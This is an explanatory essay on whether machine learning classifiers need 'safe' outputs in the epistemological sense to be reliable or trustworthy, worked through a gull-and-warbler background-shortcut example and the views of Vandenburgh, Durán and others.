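# Safety in nearby possible worlds and the reliability of machine learning classifiers

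## Accuracy, reliability and safety in classifiers

A machine learning classifier is a function that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input. A spam filter labels an email "spam" or "not spam", and a medical classifier labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no finding". A training program selects the function from a very large set of candidates. It compares a candidate's labels with the correct labels on a collection of examples, then moves step by step towards candidates that match the correct labels more closely. The trained classifier's output is the label it gives to an input. An output amounts to a claim, such as "this email is spam", that is either true or false.

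Engineers mostly judge a classifier by how often its outputs are true. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, use a different test for beliefs, which some of them now apply to classifiers. They call a belief *safe*, in a sense unrelated to harm, when it could not easily have been false. The two tests can give very different results, because a classifier that is nearly always right could still easily have been wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether such a classifier is reliable, and about whether errors in cases that never occur should count against it. Some of this disagreement is substantive, but some arises because "safety is necessary for reliability" can mean at least four different things.

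### Estimating an error rate

A classifier's error rate is the share of its outputs that are false over a stated set of inputs, and its accuracy is one minus that share. People usually want to know the error rate on inputs the classifier has not yet processed. Grote, Genin and Sullivan set out the standard theory of how to find it in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. The theory starts from a probability distribution P over pairs (X, Y), where X is an input and Y its correct label. The accuracy of a classifier f is the probability that f(X) = Y for a pair drawn at random from P.

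Nobody can inspect P directly, so developers draw a sample of N labelled pairs and measure f's success rate on it. If they chose f before looking at the sample, the success rate is an unbiased estimate of the accuracy, meaning that its average over many samples equals the accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, one of several standard results that limit the likely error of a single sample, the probability that the success rate differs from the accuracy by δ or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nδ²). With 1,000 test images and δ = 0.05, this is about 1.3%. Grote and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only before anyone draws the sample. Developers can still draw an unrepresentative sample that misleads them, but this is rare when N is large.

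Developers can't reliably estimate the accuracy of f from the same data they used to choose it, because a sufficiently flexible function can fit chance features of its sample as well as the underlying pattern. A deep neural network (the many-layered kind of function behind most image classifiers) trained on pure noise will fit the training sample very closely and then fail on anything new. Developers therefore split the data, using a training set to choose f and a separate test set to estimate its accuracy. Strictly, they can use the test set only once. If they see a disappointing score, adjust the classifier and test it again on the same images, those images have helped to choose the classifier, and the guarantee no longer holds. Splitting the data also leaves fewer examples for finding a good f.

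All of this concerns accuracy under P, the distribution that the sample came from. A hospital or a wildlife survey needs accuracy under the deployment distribution, which gives the probabilities with which different inputs, with their true labels, turn up where people use the classifier. The test score applies there too if the deployment distribution matches P. Otherwise there is a distribution shift, and the theory gives no guarantee. Grote and colleagues give the example of the virus behind COVID-19, which mutated until many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. Careful testing on held-out data from the first months of the pandemic would not have revealed the problem, because the held-out patients had the early symptoms too. A test set from the same source as the training set shares its peculiarities, so a high score doesn't show whether the classifier has learned the thing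 of interest or one of those peculiarities.

### Reliable processes

Philosophers have also defended judging a source of beliefs by how often it gets things right. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) argued that a belief is justified when a reliable process causes it, a view called process reliabilism. He based this on a comparison of the processes that produce justified and unjustified beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce unjustified beliefs and are often wrong, while perception, memory and good reasoning produce justified beliefs that are generally true. The view also fits the fact that justification comes in degrees. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat thirty yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it from far away, and distant glimpses mislead people more often.

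Two details of Goldman's account matter for classifiers. A process, as he uses the word, is a general procedure that maps inputs to outputs, because only a general procedure can have a statistical property such as producing truths 80% of the time. And the procedure need not be perfect. Processes that sometimes err still justify the beliefs they produce, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman declined to say how high the share of truths has to be; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the threshold somewhere well above one half. (He also left it open whether the share covers only what actually happens or what would happen in merely possible uses of the process as well, and a good part of the later dispute turns on that.)

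Goldman was writing about human minds and, with some hesitation, limited processes to events inside the thinker's nervous system, but his account extends easily to classifiers. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) considers a user who believes whatever label the classifier gives. The probability that this user's belief is true equals the classifier's accuracy over the relevant situations. So if accuracy in use is high, the user's beliefs are justified in Goldman's sense.

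Even if beliefs based on a classifier's outputs are justified, they may not amount to knowledge. Philosophers have accepted since the 1960s that a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge. In Bertrand Russell's example, a person looks at a clock at noon, sees that it reads twelve, and believes that it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Looking at clocks is a good way to find out the time, and her belief is true, but hardly anyone would say that she knows the time, because she was right by luck.

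### Nearby worlds and the safety condition

Safety is an attempt to specify the kind of luck that prevents a true belief from being knowledge. It uses the idea of a possible world, which is a complete way things could have been. A nearby world is one that differs little from the actual world. A world in which the person looked at the stopped clock at five past twelve instead of noon is nearby, but a world in which nobody ever invented clocks is not. A belief is safe if it is true in the nearby worlds in which the person forms it in the same way. The person's belief that it is noon is unsafe because, in the world where she looks at five past twelve, the clock still reads twelve and she forms the same belief, which is then false.

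The three best-known defenders of the condition each state it differently. Ernest Sosa (1999) used the conditional "if the person were to believe p, p would be true". Piller (2019) explains in *Beware of Safety* why this needs careful interpretation. On the standard account, such a conditional is true if p holds in the closest world in which the person believes p. But when a belief is true, that closest world is the actual one, so every true belief would count as safe, including the one about the stopped clock. To exclude any true beliefs, the condition must require p to hold across a range of close worlds. Sosa requires p to hold in all the close worlds where the person believes it on the same basis.

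Timothy Williamson also allows no error in any close world. In his 2000 formulation, someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. He counts more errors than Sosa does, because he includes false beliefs in similar propositions held on a similar basis. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Williamson thinks that we settle which cases are similar partly by asking whether the person knows, so we could not first identify the safe beliefs and then use them to work out what the person knows.

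Duncan Pritchard's version of safety is more lenient. It requires a belief to be true in all the very close worlds in which the person forms it in the same way, and in most of the other nearby ones. He developed it from an account of luck, which comes in degrees. A person is luckier if a sniper's bullet misses them by a centimetre than by a metre, because the world in which it hits them is closer.

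Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "gull". Consider the nearby worlds in which it also gives that label, and let s be the share of them in which the label is correct. On the strict version of the safety condition, which follows Sosa and Williamson, the output is safe only if s = 1. On the lenient version, which follows Pritchard, s may be slightly below 1, provided that none of the very closest worlds contains an error. Worlds in which the classifier gives another label don't count, just as a person's belief that a car is coming can be safe even though she might easily have looked the other way and formed no belief about the car. A false output is unsafe on both versions, since no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself.

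Safety has largely displaced sensitivity, a condition Robert Nozick proposed in 1981. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. This depends on whether the person still holds the belief in the closest world where it is false, however distant that world is. Safety depends only on nearby worlds, and requires the belief to be true in each one where the person still holds it.

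### Gulls and warblers

Take 1,000 photographs of birds, each showing either a gull or a warbler, against either water or land.

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Gull | 475 | 25 |
| Warbler | 25 | 475 |

Suppose a classifier responds only to the background, labelling every photograph with water in it "gull" and every photograph with land in it "warbler". It is right about the 475 gulls on water and the 475 warblers on land, and wrong about the other 50 birds, so its accuracy is 95%. A held-out test would not expose its reliance on the background, because new photographs with the same mix of birds and backgrounds would again give a score of about 95%. If the deployment distribution has that mix too, the classifier will remain 95% accurate in use.

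If a warbler replaced a gull on water and the background stayed the same, the classifier would still return "gull", because nothing it responds to would have changed, and the output would be false. Likewise, it would still return "warbler" if a gull replaced a warbler on land. All 950 true outputs are of these two kinds, so they are all unsafe if a world with the other bird on the same background counts as nearby (which some would dispute). The 50 false outputs are unsafe anyway, so on this assumption the classifier has no safe outputs, despite an accuracy of 95%.

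In a case familiar to epistemologists, Jones looks at a real barn in a field of convincing fakes and thinks "that is a barn". Most people deny that he knows this, even though that particular barn could not easily have been a fake. The error he risks is about a different object. Similarly, the gull in the photograph could not have been a warbler, but a warbler could have been sitting there when the photograph was taken. The example therefore works only if safety covers the same judgement about a different bird. Williamson's version does, because it includes similar propositions. Sosa's version concerns one proposition at a time, so it does not obviously cover this case. The broader reading seems right for classifiers, because the user gets a label, and the label is the same whichever bird was there.

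The birds in the example come from *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021), in which Makar, Packer and colleagues studied shortcuts using composite images of gulls and warblers on water and on land. A shortcut is a feature that goes with the right label in the training data but has no causal tie to it. In their set-up, changing the background does not affect the bird and changing the bird does not affect the background, so the swap in the example is well defined. They trained networks on images in which bird and background matched 90% of the time, then tested them on sets with lower and higher match rates. On tests like these, the imaginary classifier's accuracy would equal the share of birds on their usual background. It would be 95% on the original photographs, 50% if each kind of bird appeared equally often on water and on land, and 5% if the usual backgrounds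 were reversed.

Real networks are less crude. The standard test is Waterbirds, an image collection with almost exactly the proportions of the example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. *Just Train Twice* (2021) explains that the images place birds cut out of one set of photographs on backgrounds from another. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, while the validation and test sets split both kinds evenly between the two backgrounds. The images are artificial, though *ExMap* (2024) presents the 95% match as a stand-in for a distribution that could arise in real data.

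A network that responded only to the background would score close to zero on the mismatched birds. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), a network trained in the ordinary way got 60% of a mismatched group right. That is poor for a choice between two labels but far above zero, so the network must have been using the bird as well as the water. Similarly, *Mind the Tail* (2026), which is about picking smaller training sets out of larger ones, reports 52.3% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background when the selection is random, and 63.7% for random selections with a better mix of the four. The all-or-nothing classifier of the example is thus an idealised version of what ordinary training produces in part. These scores don't count unsafe outputs, since the mismatched test images are separate images and not altered versions of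 the matched ones, but they do suggest that a swap would leave the label unchanged for a fair number of matched birds.

### Four ways to take the question

Anyone who argues that the background classifier is unreliable because reliability requires safety needs to specify which outputs must be safe. For comparison, a hypothetical classifier that responds only to the bird could have the same error rate, getting 50 of the 1,000 photographs wrong because the bird in them is blurred. But if a warbler replaced a clearly visible gull, this bird-based classifier would change its output to "warbler", so the swap does not make its original output unsafe.

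On the every-output reading, a classifier is reliable only if all its outputs are safe. This is far too strong. False outputs are never safe, so one mistake in a million would make a classifier unreliable, and both classifiers above would count as unreliable simply because they make mistakes. The reading also contradicts Goldman's point that a reliable process may sometimes err. No position in the debate needs it, but it should be distinguished from the other readings, because the observation that every useful classifier makes mistakes refutes only this one.

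The every-true-output reading requires only that the classifier's correct outputs be safe. This does separate the two classifiers, since the background classifier has 950 unsafe successes and the bird-based one may have none. But a single unsafe success is enough to fail a classifier, and the bird-based one could have correctly labelled a blurry gull when it would also have labelled a warbler in the same blur "gull". Most classifiers that make mistakes presumably also have some successes in very similar cases, so in practice this reading is not much easier to satisfy than the every-output reading.

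On the most-outputs reading, a reliable classifier must have a large share of safe outputs, but some can be unsafe, whether true or false. This is the most plausible of the readings that make safety a condition on the reliability of the classifier as a whole. It is also the reading on which the example poses the greatest problem for anyone who judges reliability by error rates, because none of the background classifier's 1,000 outputs is safe, while 900 or more of the bird-based classifier's could be. Those who hold that reliability depends on how often outputs are true reject both this reading and the every-true-output reading. They consider the two classifiers equally reliable as long as the birds keep to their habitats.

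On a different view, reliability depends on how well the classifier does on inputs similar to the one at hand. Grote and colleagues attribute such a view to Buijsman (2023), on which an output can come from a reliable process even if the process does well only in a limited range of circumstances around that output, provided the range is large enough to rule out accidental success. This view bears most directly on the most-outputs reading. It replaces safety with a graded property, a high share of true outputs among similar inputs. It also allows a classifier to be reliable on some inputs and unreliable on others, so a verdict on the whole classifier would depend on how many inputs are of each kind. How the background classifier fares on this view depends on which photographs count as similar.

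Piller rejects the idea, behind both the every-true-output and the most-outputs reading, that it matters in itself whether a true output would have stayed true in nearby worlds. He distinguishes a belief's being safely true from a believer's being safe from error, and he thinks we should care only about the second. A believer is safe from error by being sensitive to the distinctions that matter for the question. If he is right, the background classifier's fault is that it cannot tell a gull from a warbler, and counting its safe outputs is at best an indirect way of showing this.

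On the remaining, single-output reading, a user may rely on an output only if that output is safe. Someone can accept this and still agree that the classifier is reliable, as Vandenburgh does. He grants that a model which tells gulls from warblers by the presence of water or land could be very reliable in the real world, since the correlation often holds. But he objects that its users are not in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and he thinks trust requires knowledge.

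On this reading, Vandenburgh objects to computational reliabilism, not to a Goldman-style theory of reliability as such. Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek first developed computational reliabilism for computer simulations, and Durán and Karin Jongsma later extended it to machine learning in medicine. As Grote and colleagues describe it, a user is justified in trusting a model that has a history of producing correct outputs. The background classifier has a history of 950 correct outputs in 1,000, so if the position rested on that history alone, its users could believe the next label, whereas Vandenburgh would tell them to look at the bird.

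## The view that a good error rate is not enough for trust

Vandenburgh's advice to look at the bird follows from an argument about trust, and nothing in that argument disputes the classifier's reliability. By trusting a classifier, Vandenburgh means treating its output as enough for belief. A doctor who trusts a cancer detector accepts its verdict on a biopsy and regards the question as settled. A doctor who weighs the verdict against other test results does not trust the detector in this sense, even if the verdict influences her a great deal. (Trust between people also has a moral side, such as confidence in someone's goodwill, which he leaves out.)

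The argument runs as follows:

1. Trusting a classifier means treating its output as enough for belief.
2. It is appropriate to believe something only if one is in a position to know it.
3. A belief that could easily have been false is not knowledge.
4. So users should not trust a classifier whose outputs are unsafe.

Premise 2 is the knowledge norm of belief, which Williamson and others defend, and premise 3 is the safety condition. Neither mentions the error rate, so pointing out that the background classifier is right 95% of the time does not challenge either premise. He grants that users of a reliable classifier have justified beliefs, but in his view justification requires only that errors be unlikely overall, while knowledge requires each judgement to stay correct under small changes in the circumstances. He therefore makes safety a condition on knowledge and, through the knowledge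 norm, on trust. A trustworthy classifier must also be reliable, which is a separate requirement.

### Stopped clocks and blue buses

Vandenburgh compares users of a classifier with a person who reads the right time from a stopped clock. Suppose a Covid detector responds partly to the empty space above a patient's shoulders in the x-ray. When it gives a correct diagnosis, its success depends partly on how the patient happened to stand, just as the clock reader's success depends partly on when she happened to look. But reading a clock is a good method that failed to give knowledge once because the clock was broken, whereas using the space above the shoulders is part of the detector's method and would remain so in any hospital.

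Vandenburgh therefore finds a closer parallel in the Blue Bus case, a hypothetical lawsuit. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence against the Blue Bus company is that it operates 80% of the city's buses. Anyone who blames the company in cases like this will be right about 80% of the time. Yet hardly anyone would say they know the company did it, because its market share would have been the same whichever company's bus had crashed. Vandenburgh adds that the figure doesn't entitle a court to stop looking for witnesses or to punish the company. A common explanation is that people need knowledge before they close a question or act on the answer, and he uses this to support the knowledge norm.

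He gives two further reasons for the comparison. A classifier can owe its accuracy to the statistics of the place where people use it. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that calls every patient healthy is 98% accurate, though its output has nothing to do with the patient. And training usually rewards accuracy alone, so any feature that predicts the label will do, whatever its connection with the thing of interest. (He grants that training for accuracy may sometimes produce reliance on the right features anyway.)

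The comparison fits the background classifier well. Of the 500 photographs with water in them, 475 show gulls, so labelling one of them "gull" is in effect a guess based on that 95% majority. The comparison fits real networks less well, because those trained on Waterbirds evidently respond to the bird as well as the water, whereas the court has only statistical evidence. Vandenburgh claims the parallel only for some classifiers, and it isn't obvious how much the bird must influence the label before the evidence stops being merely statistical.

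### Tests for the wrong features

Engineers have tools to find which features a classifier responds to. A local explanation estimates which parts of one input contributed most to the output, for instance by highlighting a region of an x-ray. If the highlighted region lies outside the patient's body, something seems to be wrong. But the highlighting doesn't show how the region affected the output, and users may be unsure which regions ought to matter.

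Vandenburgh suggests using the explanation to decide what to test. If it highlights the space above the shoulders, a tester can make an image that combines that space with healthy lungs and see whether the classifier still returns "Covid". If it does, the tester has found a false output in a nearby case, and the original diagnosis was unsafe even if it was correct. DeGrave and colleagues ran this kind of test on Covid detectors in 2021. Shortcut detection can work the same way, except that the tester starts from an assumption about how the inputs arise. If animal and background can vary separately, the tester can swap the gull for a warbler. On this account, both techniques are searches for nearby false outputs. They can show that an output is unsafe, but an unsuccessful search doesn't show that it is safe, because the tester may have changed the wrong thing.

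An irrelevant feature can also be harmless. Vandenburgh imagines a model that classifies x as 0 or 1. Its inputs are x and an irrelevant feature y, which is also 0 or 1. It computes z = x + 0.3xy and outputs "x = 1" when z is greater than 0.5.

| x | y | z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | x = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | x = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | x = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | x = 1 |

When x is 1, changing y from 0 to 1 raises z from 1 to 1.3. A local explanation for the bottom row would reasonably list y as a factor, and the model would fail a strict test for shortcuts because an intermediate step depends on y. But y never moves z across the cutoff. The output is right in all four rows, so no nearby case has a false output, and every output is safe.

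If the formula is changed to z = 0.4x + 0.6y with the same cutoff, then z is 1 when x and y are both 1, and the output "x = 1" is true. If x had been 0, z would have been 0.6 and the output would still have been "x = 1", this time falsely. The output always matches y. If x and y match 95% of the time, this model has the same accuracy and the same fault as the background classifier. A tool that reports what each feature contributes to z would list both x and y for either formula, so the report alone could not distinguish the harmless model from the faulty one. Testing both models with x changed to 0 does distinguish them. A model can therefore be safe even if it also responds to the wrong features, and Vandenburgh concludes that a suspicious explanation is evidence of a problem which further testing can overturn.

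### Causal safety

If the altered case doesn't count as nearby, these tests don't show that an output is unsafe. Vandenburgh's *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge* proposes a version of safety that doesn't use nearness. He thinks nearness gives the wrong answer in two kinds of case.

A belief can be safe without being knowledge. Someone sees a sheep-shaped rock and concludes that there is a sheep in the field, and there is one, out of sight. If the surrounding land is so inhospitable that the sheep could hardly have been anywhere else, there is no nearby world in which the belief is false, yet the person doesn't know it to be true. Similarly, if no other company ran buses near the crash, the belief that Blue Bus caused it is safe even if the believer's only evidence is the 80% figure.

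Other beliefs seem to be knowledge without being safe. In a case adapted from Juan Comesaña, Judy truthfully tells John that a party will be at Andy's house. Andy doesn't want John there and has asked Judy to warn him if she invites John, so he can move the party. John happens to introduce himself as Jack, so Judy gives no warning and the party stays where it is. John could easily have used his real name and ended up with a false belief. Still, he seems to know where the party is, because he heard it from someone telling the truth.

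Vandenburgh looks instead at the causal relationship between the fact and the evidence. Let S mean that there is a sheep and A that there appears to be one. Two kinds of error can disturb the link between them. A trigger T occurs when something else, such as a rock, produces the appearance of a sheep. An inhibitor I occurs when something prevents a real sheep from being visible. Then

A = (S and not I) or T.

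Each of the eight combinations of S, T and I is a possible world. A belief is causally safe if it is true in every *causally relevant* world where the person has the same evidence. A world is causally relevant if each error in it either also occurs in the actual world or has a probability above some cutoff π given the evidence.

In ordinary good conditions, triggers and inhibitors are improbable and absent, so we can ignore worlds that contain them. In every remaining world where there appears to be a sheep, there is one, so the belief is causally safe. When the person is looking at a rock, a trigger is actually present. The world with a rock and no sheep is then relevant, however inhospitable the surrounding land is, and the belief is causally unsafe. John's belief about the party is causally safe even though Andy nearly moved the party, because hosts rarely move a party after announcing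 it and Andy didn't move this one.

The cutoff applies only to errors in causal links. In the Blue Bus case, nothing causally links the company's market share to the particular crash, so the bus's owner is an independent variable. Both of its values are relevant, and would be even if the company ran 99% of the buses. The same reasoning explains why nobody knows in advance that a lottery ticket will lose, however many tickets there are. By contrast, Vandenburgh holds that an eyewitness who is right about 80% of the time can give people knowledge of who caused the crash, because the crash caused the testimony. This matches how many people react to the two kinds of evidence, but it requires counting a 20% chance of error as negligible. He leaves open whether π is the same in every case.

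Whether the background classifier's outputs are causally safe depends on the causal model. In Makar and colleagues' composite images, the bird is an independent variable, like the owner of the bus. A warbler on the same water is causally relevant however rarely it occurs, so all 950 true outputs are causally unsafe, whether or not the swapped photograph counts as nearby.

The result may be the opposite for wild birds. Water plausibly attracts gulls, and if it does, it causes both the bird's presence and the label "gull". The party case has the same structure, because Andy's plan caused both Judy's testimony and the party's location. A warbler on water would then be an error in a causal link, with a probability of 5% (25 in 500) given the label. If π is high enough for the eyewitness to pass, this error is negligible and the 475 correct "gull" labels are causally safe.

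Vandenburgh recognises that habitat influences which animals turn up. He suggests that we might treat animal and background as independent anyway, because one can intervene on each separately or because other factors explain much of the connection between them. He needs one of these reasons to work, because otherwise his criterion could approve the classifier he uses as an example of a shortcut.

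A belief can also be causally safe but improbable, as Vandenburgh acknowledges. Suppose 50 people say they will come to a party and each has a 10% chance of not turning up. If a 10% error is negligible, and everyone does come, the belief that all 50 would come was causally safe. Yet if the guests decide independently, the chance that all of them come is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. Similarly, a program that reads a 50-character serial number with 90% accuracy per character would nearly always get the number wrong, but its rare successes could be causally safe. Causal safety therefore cannot replace a good error rate.

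### Does belief require knowledge?

The knowledge norm is probably the most disputable premise in the argument. The woman who looks at the stopped clock has no reason to doubt it, so it seems odd to say that she shouldn't believe the time it shows. A defender can answer that her belief is blameless but still defective. That is reasonable, but it makes the norm less useful to someone deciding whether to believe a label, since users can rarely tell whether an output is safe. The norm makes more sense as a standard for the people who build and deploy classifiers, because they can run tests.

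People also often act sensibly without knowledge. A doctor who thinks a patient probably has meningitis starts treatment before the test results arrive. A user of the background classifier can believe that the bird is *very probably* a gull, which the error rate supports, and act on that. This is consistent with Vandenburgh's argument, because the user isn't treating the label as enough for outright belief. But then many uses of classifiers involve no trust in his sense, and the argument doesn't apply to them.

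The Blue Bus case gives the norm less support than it first appears to, because courts may have reasons of fairness for refusing to punish a company over its market share. Vandenburgh himself notes that what one can know and what the company should be liable for may be different questions. He also gives the example of a person who says what she knows 90% of the time and makes things up the other 10%. Few of us would trust her, and Vandenburgh thinks our reasons are epistemic. But people resent being lied to however rarely it happens, so it is hard to tell how much of their distrust concerns knowledge.

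### From the user's belief to the classifier

Even if the norm is correct, it applies to users' beliefs, and the conclusion is about a classifier. Vandenburgh says that a trustworthy algorithm puts its users in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Applied to every output, this standard would be as unreasonable as the every-output reading of reliability. He presumably intends something weaker, since human eyesight sometimes errs and still gives us knowledge. But then he needs to say how many outputs, and which ones, can fall short of the standard before the classifier stops being trustworthy.

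A user's belief can also be safe when the output is not. Suppose a birdwatcher checks each label from the background classifier and corrects the wrong ones before the user sees them. The output "gull" is still unsafe, but the user's belief is safe, because the birdwatcher would have corrected the label if the bird had been a warbler.

Epistemologists have an older dispute over whether the same thing happens when people learn from each other. Goldberg (2005), in *Testimonial knowledge through unsafe testimony*, offered two cases in which a hearer supposedly gains knowledge from a speaker whose statement is unsafe. Pelling (2013), in *Testimony, testimonial belief, and safety*, finds both cases open to objection but defends the same conclusion using a case with a different structure. *On the possibility of knowledge through unsafe testimony* points out that a single successful case would undermine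 the main reason for thinking such knowledge impossible, which is that a lack of safety passes from speaker to hearer. For classifiers, the birdwatcher seems to be such a case. Vandenburgh accepts that human checks can reduce the problem, so his conclusion is best read as a warning against trusting an unsafe classifier on its own.

Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that a simple version of one way to avoid these complications fails. The approach is to define trustworthiness as a property of the classifier, such as giving the same output on all sufficiently similar inputs. Suppose that any realistic image of a handwritten digit can be turned into any other by gradual changes that keep it realistic throughout. Suppose also that the label "2" is trustworthy only if, wherever the classifier gives it, it gives it to every image within some fixed distance. If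 one image is labelled "2", the images just beside it must also get "2", then the images beside those, and so on, until every realistic image has the label. A classifier therefore meets the condition only if it labels every image "2" or none.

This result doesn't apply to safety, at least as a condition on outputs, because safety allows the output to change when the digit does. If a classifier switches from "2" to "3" exactly where the correct label switches, it fails Hornischer's test at the boundary, but all its outputs could be safe.

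### The reliabilist reply

Reliabilists can reject the whole approach. According to Vandenburgh, Mishra (2021) holds in *Transparent AI* that bad results from an interpretability test matter only if they lead to unreliable performance in practice. One attraction of this view is that people can measure performance, whereas it is hard to determine what goes on inside a classifier. Durán (2023), in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, similarly holds that signs of reliability outside the algorithm, such as validation, can justify belief in its outputs even if no one has shown how it works inside.

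The model with z = x + 0.3xy gives reliabilists some support, since it uses an odd feature and never makes a mistake. Reliabilists can also explain why odd features usually worry people. A Covid detector that responds to the space above the shoulders may do badly at a hospital that positions its patients differently, and a bird classifier that responds to water may do badly in a zoo. In both examples, the odd feature is a reason to worry about future performance, which reliabilists can explain without appealing to knowledge.

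The two sides disagree about whether to trust the classifier if the warning turns out to be false. Suppose a user had a guarantee that gulls and warblers would keep to their present habitats, so that the background classifier would stay 95% accurate for as long as anyone used it. On the view Vandenburgh attributes to Mishra, the classifier's reliance on water would be no reason for distrust. Vandenburgh would still tell the user not to treat the label as settling which bird it is, since a warbler on the same water would have received the same label. He also thinks people can reasonably object when an algorithm uses the wrong features to make decisions about them. That objection seems strong for a patient or a loan applicant, but it is moral, and a reliabilist could accept it without accepting the knowledge norm.

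## The view that reliability depends on how often outputs are true

A reliabilist who would trust the background classifier needs a definition of reliability that the classifier satisfies. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave one in a 2020 talk, although he was arguing that reliabilism is the wrong theory for neural networks. Durán (2025) quotes the definition in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* and defends reliabilism against Humphreys's argument. According to Humphreys, an instrument provides a basis for knowing a fact when a reliable process formed its output and the output accurately represents that fact or another fact that entails it. A process is reliable if it "produces a high proportion of accurate output representations".

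By this definition, the background classifier is reliable if 95% is a high proportion, and anyone who gets a true label from it then has a basis for knowing which bird is in the photograph. Vandenburgh would disagree, but Humphreys' definition includes no condition on what the classifier would have returned for a different bird.

### Track record and propensity

The definition leaves open which outputs make up the proportion. They could be the outputs the classifier has actually given, but this track record can be good by chance. A program that tosses a coin to choose between "gull" and "warbler" has a one in eight chance of labelling its first three photographs correctly, and nobody would call it reliable if it did. A classifier that has never been used has no track record, yet it seems that it could still be reliable.

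In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) prefers to define reliability as a propensity, a tendency to give true outputs over a range of cases, whether or not those cases occur. He follows William Alston, who calls an instrument reliable if it would usually give good results over "an appropriate range of cases". On this definition, the coin-tossing program has a propensity of 50%, whatever happens in its first three trials.

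Durán treats the choice between the two definitions as unimportant for his purposes, but it matters for the dispute about safety. Anyone who judges a classifier by its propensity already counts outputs that the classifier may never give, so they can't dismiss an error because it never happened. They still don't require each output to be safe, because a propensity is a share of outputs across a range of cases and so allows some errors. The background classifier's propensity is 95% over photographs with the original mix of birds and backgrounds, even if all its outputs are unsafe, but only 50% over an even mix. The propensity therefore depends on which range of cases is "appropriate", in Alston's word, and reliabilists disagree about how to choose that range.

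### What a test score can establish

Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so users have to infer it, and the obvious evidence is past success. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, calls this kind of inference brute inductive and argues that it can't by itself justify believing that a deep neural network is reliable. One of his reasons is that training can produce many networks with equally good test scores that behave very differently in use, and a developer can't tell from the score which of them she has.

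His other reason is that rare kinds of input can be common when taken together. Suppose there are 1,000 unusual kinds of photograph, each making up one in 100,000 inputs. Together they make up 1% of inputs, but a test set of 1,000 photographs will contain only about ten unusual ones, so about 990 of the unusual kinds will go untested.

A tester can estimate the overall error rate even when there are many rare kinds of input, as long as the deployment distribution matches the test distribution. Hoeffding's inequality uses only whether each output is true or false, so the number of rare kinds doesn't affect it. But the tester doesn't learn which rare inputs cause errors, or how bad those errors are.

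Duede then asks whether the grounds for relying on other sources could carry over to deep networks:

- *Physically mediated instruments.* In a Geiger counter, radiation sets off a cascade of electrons that produces the reading. Users can rely on such a causal link without understanding it, as Galileo did when he improved his telescopes without an adequate theory of lenses.
- *Theoretically mediated instruments.* A computer simulation carries out a procedure based on known principles, so users can check whether the principles apply to the case at hand.
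- *Experts.* An expert is reliable because she has good reasons for her claims.

Duede thinks deep networks fit none of these descriptions. A learned function produces the label, no law of nature guarantees that the function tracks the bird, and nobody can state the principles it embodies. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on such networks, but thinks the justification must be of a new kind.

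A reliabilist can accept all of this, because it concerns the evidence for reliability, not what reliability is. In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, Rathkopf (2025) likewise remains a reliabilist while objecting that judging a model by its track record alone reduces the theory of scientific knowledge to accounting. He writes about generative models, which produce things like protein structures instead of choosing from fixed labels. He assesses the whole workflow in which scientists use such a model, including how they filter out its errors using what they already know. The birdwatcher who corrects the background classifier's labels would be part of such a workflow.

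### Reliability indicators

Computational reliabilism is the most developed attempt to say what besides past success should count. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán defines it as the view that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. On this view, a reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, and to achieve this, people must have specified, coded and maintained it using "reliability indicators", which are methods and practices that support its reliability. Durán compares these indicators with what makes people confident in a microscope, such as the laws of optics behind its design and a scientific community able to judge what people see through it.

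Durán sorts the indicators into three types. The first, technical performance, includes accuracy, validation against independent data, tolerance of changes in the domain, and the use of data from outside the training distribution. The last two concern cases that haven't come up in the algorithm's use, so its track record doesn't cover them. Durán's example of failure is Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses.

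The second type concerns the scientific knowledge that goes into the algorithm, including the judgement of the experts who help build it. BenevolentAI, a system that identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19, uses a network of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. Durán thinks its outputs are better justified than those of an imaginary twin that suggests a drug by analysing data without such structure. Researchers could still accept the twin's suggestion, but only after clinical trials.

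The third type is social, and covers debate, replication and testing by the relevant community. Durán describes a network that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but physicians assumed it applied to patients receiving the same care, whereas the patients in the data had received different care depending on their medical background. This looks very much like a problem of safety, because a physician who relied on the label to give an asthmatic patient less care might remove what made the label true.

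Goldman's original theory doesn't require anyone to know that a process is reliable. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that computational reliabilism, by contrast, requires people to give reasons for thinking that the process is reliable. The indicators supply those reasons. It is less clear whether they are only evidence of reliability or part of what makes an algorithm reliable, and this matters for one of Durán's examples below.

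### Outputs that are true by luck

Sometimes a random fault disrupts a computation but the output happens to be true. Durán says that such an output is by definition not an error, and that a reliabilist has little reason to care whether a faulty process produced it. The safety view holds the opposite, that a true output does not give knowledge if it is true by luck.

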